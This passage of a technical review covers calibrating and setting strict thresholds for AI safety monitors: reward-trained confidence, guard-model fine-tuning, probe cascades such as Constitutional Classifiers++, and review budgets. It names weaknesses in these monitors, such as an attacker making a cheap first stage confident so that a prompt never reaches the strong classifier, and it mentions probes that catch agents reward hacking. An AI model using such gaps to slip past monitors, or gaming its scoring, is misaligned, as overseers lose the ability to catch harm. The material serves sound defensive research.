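RLCR had almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA as training with a 0/1 reward (62.1% against 63.0%), and it greatly improved both the calibration of stated confidence and how well it ranked answers. Answer-token probability still ranked HotpotQA answers best, despite its very poor calibration, but it had no such advantage on the other datasets.

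On maths, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 10%, but the classifier ranked answers much better (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). A short round of supervised training on 500 uncertainty analyses raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 9% without the analysis, while a model trained with a 0/1 reward had an ECE of 34% even when it wrote one. Different analyses of the same answer usually led to similar confidence, so averaging the confidence from several analyses improved the Brier score only modestly. Stated confidence can be accurate but still coarse. Fan and colleagues found that it had fewer than ten effective values after training with two methods of this kind.

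*RL-ARC* by Lee and Lee (2026) has the model state its confidence in both its answer and its reasoning. When the answer is right, it penalises the squared gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it penalises the square of the confidence in the reasoning. With these penalties, honesty is no longer exactly optimal. If both penalties have weight λ and the answer has probability p of being right, the best stated confidence in the answer is p/(1 + λp(1 − p)). For p = 0.7 and λ = 1, this is 0.58. Because this value still rises with p, ideal training would understate confidence but rank cases correctly.

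With Qwen3-8B, *RL-ARC* reached an AUROC of 0.83 on maths, against 0.76 for RLCR. A separate classifier also reached 0.83, but its ECE was higher (20% against 15% for *RL-ARC*). On other kinds of question, *RL-ARC* reached an AUROC of 0.69, RLCR 0.66 and the classifier 0.57. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier ranked maths answers far better, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.60 for *RL-ARC* and 0.58 for RLCR. An operator with labelled cases from stable traffic may therefore do as well with a separate classifier as with calibration rewards, which have a clearer advantage on new tasks.

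Antunes and colleagues argue that a tool that gives verdicts directly doesn't need reinforcement learning. If the tool samples a verdict to which it gave probability pₐ, and receives a reward of 1 − pₐ when the verdict is right and −pₐ when it is wrong, the average update is exactly half the update from minimising the Brier score. This reward therefore has the same optimum as the Brier score, which a 0/1 reward does not, but when the label is known, minimising the score directly avoids the noise from sampling.

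The experiments use log loss and the Brier score together. Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, while the bounded Brier score limits the influence of wrong labels. The choice of score matters at the top of the scale. If the true probability is 0.999 and the model states 0.99, its expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than if it had stated 0.999, but its expected log loss is 0.0067 worse. A Brier reward alone therefore gives a model almost no incentive to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, even if a strict threshold would fall between them.

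### Ordinal regression in reward models

*WildReward*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), trains on the order of grades instead of pairs of responses. The team extracted about 186,000 examples of user feedback from WildChat and graded them from 1, for explicit rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction. The model estimates the probabilities that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, with a log loss for each, and its score is

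1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3).

Probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 give a score of 3.05. Scores can take many values between 1 and 4, but they will cluster near 4 if all three probabilities approach 1.

Peng and colleagues converted the score gap between two responses into a confidence, using half of the test pairs to fit the conversion. *WildReward*'s ECE on the other half was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. Keeping only pairs with a gap above 0.2 raised accuracy to 87% but excluded about half of the pairs.

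*WildReward* also separated liked from disliked responses across 948 conversations better than several models trained on pairs. A single threshold depends on this kind of separation, but the test labels came from the same source and labelling process as *WildReward*'s training data, so the loss may explain only part of the gain. The *Poolwise* experiments are better evidence that training on absolute ratings makes scores more comparable across prompts, because they compared otherwise identical models.

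Training a model to respect the order of grades does not guarantee better verdicts. Bisharat and colleagues tried four ordinal methods on the cyberbullying comments, and all four had lower F1 scores (0.587 to 0.674) than an ordinary three-way classifier (0.682).

Small changes in the labels had a much larger effect. Users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints. Without these corrections, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts it should refuse and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts. The labels mostly changed how often the model refused, and a developer could mistake that for an effect of the loss.

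### Training on the highest-scoring harmless cases

As explained earlier, log loss does little to reorder cases that already have extreme scores. A partial-AUROC loss instead compares harmful cases with the highest-scoring harmless ones. One simple version is the average of

log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)),

where i is any harmful case and j is one of the top 1% of harmless cases. Suppose a harmful case has a logit of 6 and a top harmless one has a logit of 7. Ordinary log loss pushes the harmful logit up with a slope of only 0.0025, since the verdict is already right. The pairwise loss has a slope of 0.73, because the order is wrong.

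A training batch with 64 harmless cases contains, on average, only 0.64 cases from the highest-scoring 1%, so the developer needs large batches or a stored set of difficult cases. Mislabelled cases are also likely to dominate that top 1%. If 1% of the cases labelled harmless are actually harmful and score high, they could fill it entirely, and training would then lower the scores of harmful cases.

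*Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (2025) tests a related loss on tabular data. After a warm-up on all the data, it compares every anomaly with a subset of the normal cases, which it reselects during training. But it sets the threshold to catch every anomaly in the training data, aiming for high recall rather than a low FPR. Its results are a poor guide to how such a loss would work in a guard model or deception probe.

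### Strict-threshold results for probes and guard models

Most available results at strict thresholds concern simpler choices, such as how to fit a probe and which examples to include. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares ways of finding a direction in a model's activations that indicates harmful intent. Linear discriminant analysis had an average AUROC of 0.975 and a recall of 70.6% at 1% FPR, compared with 0.962 and 60.7% for a method based on angles. The standard deviation of recall across models was 10 to 15 points, so the method that is better on average may not be better for every model.

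AUROC can also be useless for choosing a probe's settings. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), probes trained on 100 examples per class had a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 at every strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights). Choosing the first tied setting would have meant using the strongest penalty, which reduced the probe to the difference between the two class averages. The researchers used log loss to break the tie. A developer with a strict FPR limit could instead use harder validation cases and compare recall at that limit.

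Experiments could also vary the ratio of harmful to harmless training examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that attention probes for spam often had high recall when trained on balanced data, although their AUROC was lower when negatives greatly outnumbered positives.

For guard models, the choice of harmless examples can matter more than the number of harmful ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on different mixtures. The table gives recall on 105 harmful requests that a model had answered, and FPR on three kinds of harmless prompt.

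| Training data | Recall | FPR, direct wording | FPR, indirect wording | FPR, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Reworded harmful requests | 99.0% | 1.0% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Same, plus harmless counterparts | 90.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 29.6% |
| Same, plus harmless prompts with alarming words and distillation | 90.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

Training on harmful requests alone made the guard flag indirect wording, whether or not the request was harmful. Adding harmless counterparts removed almost all of these false alarms but lowered recall by 8.5 points. False alarms on XSTest then fell by more than half after training added the prompts with alarming words and distillation, which trains the verdict probabilities towards those of a teacher model. The final version's false alarm rate on XSTest was still 13.3%, far above a 1% limit, so its threshold would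 not suit traffic full of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Developers can also leave a monitor unchanged and train a second model to rank its alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) does this with as few as 40 non-alarms that people have verified as safe. The test set had 4,054 alarms, of which 638 were false. When 5% of the alarms were reviewed, the second model found 42.4% more of the false ones than PULDA, an earlier method.

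The table compares the main training choices. "None" means the experiments above did not measure recall at that limit in an oversight tool.

| Method | Effect on calibration | Effect on ranking | Evidence at 1% FPR or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Can bring probabilities closer to annotators' shares | Worse for separating correct from wrong image labels; no gain in identifying contested text | None |
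| Logit normalisation | Does not produce calibrated probabilities | Repairs much of the damage from smoothing, but creates ties with two centred logits | None |
| Soft labels | Better, though a correction after training gives most of the gain | Better at identifying contested cases; no clear gain on severe comments | None |
| Calibration rewards | Much better than a 0/1 reward | Better for stated confidence, but a separate classifier is sometimes better still | None |
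| Ordinal regression | Lower ECE than one conventional reward model | Better across prompts, though the training data also differed | None |
| Partial-AUROC loss | Not its aim | Directly targets the order near the threshold | None |
| Choice of probe-fitting method | Not compared | Average AUROC of 0.975 against 0.962 | Recall of 70.6% against 60.7% at 1% FPR |
| Harmless counterparts in guard training | Not compared | Far fewer false alarms on indirect wording | Recall of about 90% with 0.7% to 1.0% FPR on direct wording, but 13% to 30% on XSTest |

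## Spending a limited review budget: evidence from systems built for deployment

An operator whose tool ranks cases well still has to decide which ones to review more closely. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Reviewing even 20,000 incidents for half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Automated monitoring also takes substantial compute. OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

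Operators usually ration review by starting with the highest-scoring cases, or by using a lightweight first stage to choose which cases go to a more compute-intensive model or a person. Saturated scores can undermine both approaches.

### Two streams with the same top score

Suppose an operator monitors coding agents and customer-service agents. Each stream has 100 cases at the top score, but 10% of these are harmful in the coding stream and only 2% in the customer-service stream. The operator can review 100 cases. An even split finds 5 + 1 = 6 harmful cases on average, the same as drawing 100 of the 200 tied cases at random. Reviewing only the coding cases finds 10. The operator can't tell from the scores which stream to favor, because all 200 are identical.

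A small pilot can help show which stream has the higher harm rate. Suppose the operator reviews 20 random cases from each stream, then spends the other 60 reviews on whichever stream had more harmful cases, tossing a coin if the counts are equal. This picks the coding stream about 88% of the time and finds 7.6 harmful cases on average. Results from earlier reviews can replace the pilot if harm rates are stable.

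Operators should therefore rank groups of tied cases by the share they expect to be harmful and by how severe the harm would be. If 5% of coding cases with a score of 9 are harmful, compared with 1% of customer-service cases with a score of 10, the coding cases should come first. But if a harmful customer-service case did more than five times as much damage as a harmful coding case, the customer-service cases should come first.

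### Deferring the cases in the middle

In the two-threshold design described earlier, Kramár and colleagues used their Gemini probes to classify cases with extreme scores and passed the rest, about 8%, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 8% figure comes from a test, not from live Gemini traffic.

This design can correct the probe's errors only when their scores fall between the two thresholds. Suppose the first stage scores 80 of 100 harmful cases above the upper threshold and the other 20 below it, and the second stage catches 90% of the harmful cases it receives. If all 20 fall between the two thresholds, the second stage catches 18 of them and recall is 98%. If 15 fall below the lower threshold, the second stage receives only five, and recall is 84.5%. False alarms have the same problem, since a harmless case above the upper threshold counts as an attack without reaching the second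 stage. Hu's method of sending the least confident verdicts to reviewers has the same weakness. A classifier that reasons in writing could therefore be a poor first stage, since its errors often have extreme scores too.

Doubtful cases need scores that set them apart, even if those scores are not near 0.5. If most errors score between 0.98 and 0.999, an operator can defer the cases in that range. Kramár and colleagues place their thresholds on logits, which makes such a range easier to use. Ties are harder to handle because the operator has to defer all the tied cases, none of them, or a random selection.

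The team first tried a band centered on the decision threshold, then let its two ends move independently. One combination of probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so almost all the combination's cost came from the deferred cases. Past a certain point, deferring more cases raised the error, presumably because the probe was right about some cases that Flash got wrong. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

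### A threshold from weighted errors

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of errors on validation data, rather than fixing an FPR limit. The data was made up of ordinary prompts and short requests for help with cyberattacks. The false-positive rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, and the rate of missed attacks had a weight of 5. Under these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if recall rises by at least ten percentage points for each point added to the FPR. With a million harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, that means accepting up to 10,000 more false alarms to catch ten more attacks.

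This rule always produces a threshold, even when an FPR limit would rule out every threshold that flags anything. In the earlier example, 1.5% of harmless cases and 60% of harmful ones had the top score. Flagging only those cases gives a weighted sum of 50 × 1.5 + 5 × 40 = 275, while flagging nothing gives 5 × 100 = 500, so the rule flags them. An operator with a 1% FPR limit couldn't, so a low weighted error doesn't guarantee that a detector can flag anything within a strict FPR limit.

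The probe the team selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts and 1.2% of very long ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless single-turn questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about it. The team considered occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable and gave them a weight of only 2 in the test error. A company whose customers work in cybersecurity might choose differently.

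### Sending every high score to a second stage

Anthropic's researchers instead rechecked the high scores. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested several cheap first stages for detecting requests about biological weapons. Prompts below a threshold passed as harmless, and a classifier built from the largest model judged the rest. The average cost per prompt is

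C = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage sends on. The formula ignores harmful prompts because they make up a negligible share of real traffic. If the first stage costs 0.1% as much as the second and sends on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the second stage on everything.

Since f is the first stage's FPR, a saturation floor in the first stage sets a minimum on the compute the second stage uses. If 15% of harmless prompts share the top score, the second stage has to examine at least that many. This takes a lot of compute, but the second stage can still separate the tied prompts and bring the final FPR within the limit. Ties at the bottom are more dangerous because if a harmful prompt has the same low score as most harmless traffic, the first stage can't send it on without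 sending on most of the traffic too.

The two best first stages were a linear probe that scored each token and took the highest moving average of the scores, and a copy of the main model with only its last layer retrained. Both cut costs by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. Because the real costs are confidential, the study assumes for illustration that the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and the retrained copy 4.25%. On those assumptions, the probe can send on up to 9.9% of harmless prompts and still achieve a tenfold saving, while the retrained copy can send on up to 5.75%.

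Adding a weaker first stage sometimes made the system slightly better than the strong classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes. For example, suppose the strong classifier alone would catch 90 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 10 harmless ones. If the first stage passes on 89 of those 90 but only 5 of those 10, the system raises half as many false alarms and misses one more harmful prompt.

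These results come from fixed test data. The people who wrote the most realistic attacks in the test set were targeting other classifiers and didn't know about the probes. The team warned that if an attacker makes the weak model certain that a prompt is harmless, the prompt will never reach the strong model. They suggested sorting prompts into harmless, harmful and unsure, and sending only the unsure ones to the strong model, as the Gemini design later did. That would save more compute, but the strong model would no longer check confident false alarms.

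The study measured the area under the ROC curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10% rather than choosing a single threshold. The team considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and recall at a single FPR too noisy. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. This makes the measure sensitive to saturation. If a tool has a saturation floor of 1.5%, no threshold that flags anything can reach the FPRs in the lowest 59% of the logarithmic range, compared with 14% on a linear scale.

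### Costs and averaged logits in *Constitutional Classifiers++*

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a system for real traffic whose first stage is a probe. The table compares it with three earlier designs, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

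| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then language-model classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

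Replacing one exchange classifier with two language-model stages cut costs by a factor of 5.4, but a newer second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three. The cascade itself saved much less, because its first stage cost a third as much as the second and ran on every exchange. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange and runs on a tenth of exchanges, the average cost per exchange is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

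The probe removed almost all of that computation because it uses activations that the main model produces anyway. In a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic alongside the live safeguards, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Compute use on the same scale is therefore about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.433 and an 18-fold reduction from running the classifier on everything. The team had found a hundredfold reduction on a stored set of attacks, so the stored data was a poor guide to how often real traffic would need the second stage.

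For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score combines both logits:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

As with the combined judges described earlier, one extreme logit can outweigh the other, so a confident mistake by the probe can survive the second stage. With the classifier's logit fixed at −4, a probe logit of 10 gives a combined logit of 3.7, or a probability of 0.98. A probe logit of 3 gives a combined logit of −0.15, or a probability of 0.46.

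In tests on stored attacks, combining the probe with a small classifier worked better than using either alone. The team chose the weights using the test data, which slightly favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the classifier's was lower than that between the scores of two language-model classifiers. The team gives this as the reason the combination works well.

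The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to defeat is weaker. It rests on one serious vulnerability. The 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate of serious vulnerabilities runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the rates of all three earlier systems.

### Smoothing scores during a response

The probe scores an exchange at every token, so the system can step in before a response is complete. A single high score sends the exchange to the second stage. A long harmless response therefore carries the same risk of false alarms as a long agent run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on the mean logit over 16 tokens. One spurious logit of 20 among fifteen of −4 gives a mean of −2.5, which is well on the harmless side. In use, the system replaces this mean with a moving average that needs less memory.

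The 2025 probe applied a sigmoid to each token's logit before averaging, which made all large logits count almost equally. The later probe kept the differences between large logits, but neither study tests this change separately.

The training loss also discourages middling scores that only reflect missing information. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful. If the probe is trained to predict the whole exchange's label at every token, ordinary log loss is lowest when the shared beginning gets a 0.5 probability of harm. The modified loss weights each position in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed logit, so a position with a logit of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a logit of −4. Scoring the beginning as harmless then adds almost nothing to the loss, while confident false alarms still add a lot. Smoothing and weighting each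 reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

The team trained the probe on probabilities from a larger classifier, but ordinary harmful-or-harmless labels worked about as well. Graded labels weren't enough to improve detection in the cyberbullying experiments either.

### Thresholds set on ordinary chats

The original Constitutional Classifiers system from 2025, which added 23% to compute, had separate classifiers for prompts and responses. In newer tests of that design, the team set thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to the final 0.05%, therefore happened before the team added the probe, probably because of stricter thresholds and retrained classifiers.

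The two systems had the same WildChat target but different refusal rates in production. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of traffic, about half the rate of the separate classifiers. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap. A public collection of chats is a useful starting point for setting a threshold, but an operator still needs to measure the flag rate on its own traffic.

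A low average rate can also hide a problem for one group of users. With thresholds set to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Scientists make up a small part of ordinary chat traffic, so many more of them could face refusals without changing the overall rate much.

### Recall across several layers

Newer systems can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, followed by a human response. If cases pass through four automated layers in turn and each sends on 90% of the harmful cases it receives, only 66% reach a person. Testing only the first layer would suggest a recall of 90%, so it is better to run known harmful cases through the whole system and count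 how many reach a person.

Probes are attractive as a first layer because they take little enough compute to run on everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for agents that exploit flaws in how their work is scored instead of doing the task. The company found a clear internal signal for this behaviour and presents the probes as a way to detect it in real time.

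Classifiers that need little compute can also help researchers decide what to examine before a system is deployed. OpenAI's LASER method combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to look for the most valuable data for safety evaluations. As in a review queue, the aim is to reserve resource-intensive analysis for cases where it is likely to be most informative.

### Random reviews of low-scoring cases

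An operator who reviews only flagged cases can measure how many flags are right but not how much harm the tool misses. If the tool confidently gives a new kind of attack a low score, the operator may never find out. Some reviews should therefore go to randomly chosen cases that the tool passed.

These samples need to be large because harm is rare. Suppose a million passed conversations include 50 harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any. If a sample of 3,000 contains none, the operator can be 95% confident that the million include fewer than about 1,000 harmful conversations, which is a weak guarantee if even one missed attack could be serious.

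Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more harmful cases per review. Suppose 1,000 cases score just below it and 99,000 score much lower, and reviewers examine 100 from each group. If they find five harmful cases in the first group, they would estimate 50 in that group. If they find none in the second, its harm rate could be as high as 3%, or about 2,900 harmful cases. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low scores, so the operator still needs to sample them. Saturation limits this approach because an operator can't pick out the more doubtful cases among thousands that share the lowest score.

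In a two-stage system, the second stage can do most of the checking. At the escalation rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a random sample of 1% of the exchanges that the probe would otherwise pass comes to 0.945% of all traffic. Checking this sample would increase the second stage's workload by about 17%. With a million exchanges a day, the sample would contain about 9,450. If the second stage wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, people would have to read nine or ten false alarms a day. If 0.005% of the passed exchanges were harmful, the sample would contain about one harmful exchange every two days. People should also read some exchanges that both stages passed, because both may miss the same kinds of harm.

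Random reviews reduce the number of harmful cases an operator can expect to find, but the reduction can be small. In the example with two streams, moving ten of the 100 reviews from coding to customer service lowers the expected number from 10 to 9.2. The operator then has some chance of noticing if harm becomes more common in customer service.

### Unpublished score distributions

The main texts of the Gemini probe paper and *Constitutional Classifiers++* include neither a score histogram nor the share of cases with tied scores, but their flag rates limit how many cases could have tied at the top score. A system that flags 0.05% of traffic can't give its top score to more than 0.05% of that traffic, so the saturation floor of the final *Constitutional Classifiers++* system was at most about 0.05%. Likewise, the selected Gemini probe's floor was at most 0.7% on short coding prompts. Neither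 system had the severe ties that ruled out thresholds for some agent monitors in the Oxford benchmark.

The flag rates don't show how many harmful cases had very low first-stage scores, or how often a confident probe score outweighed a correct second-stage verdict. The companies could answer these questions by publishing the first-stage scores of known harmful cases and the share of those cases that reached each later stage. Summary figures from test data would be enough, so the companies wouldn't need to release any user conversations.
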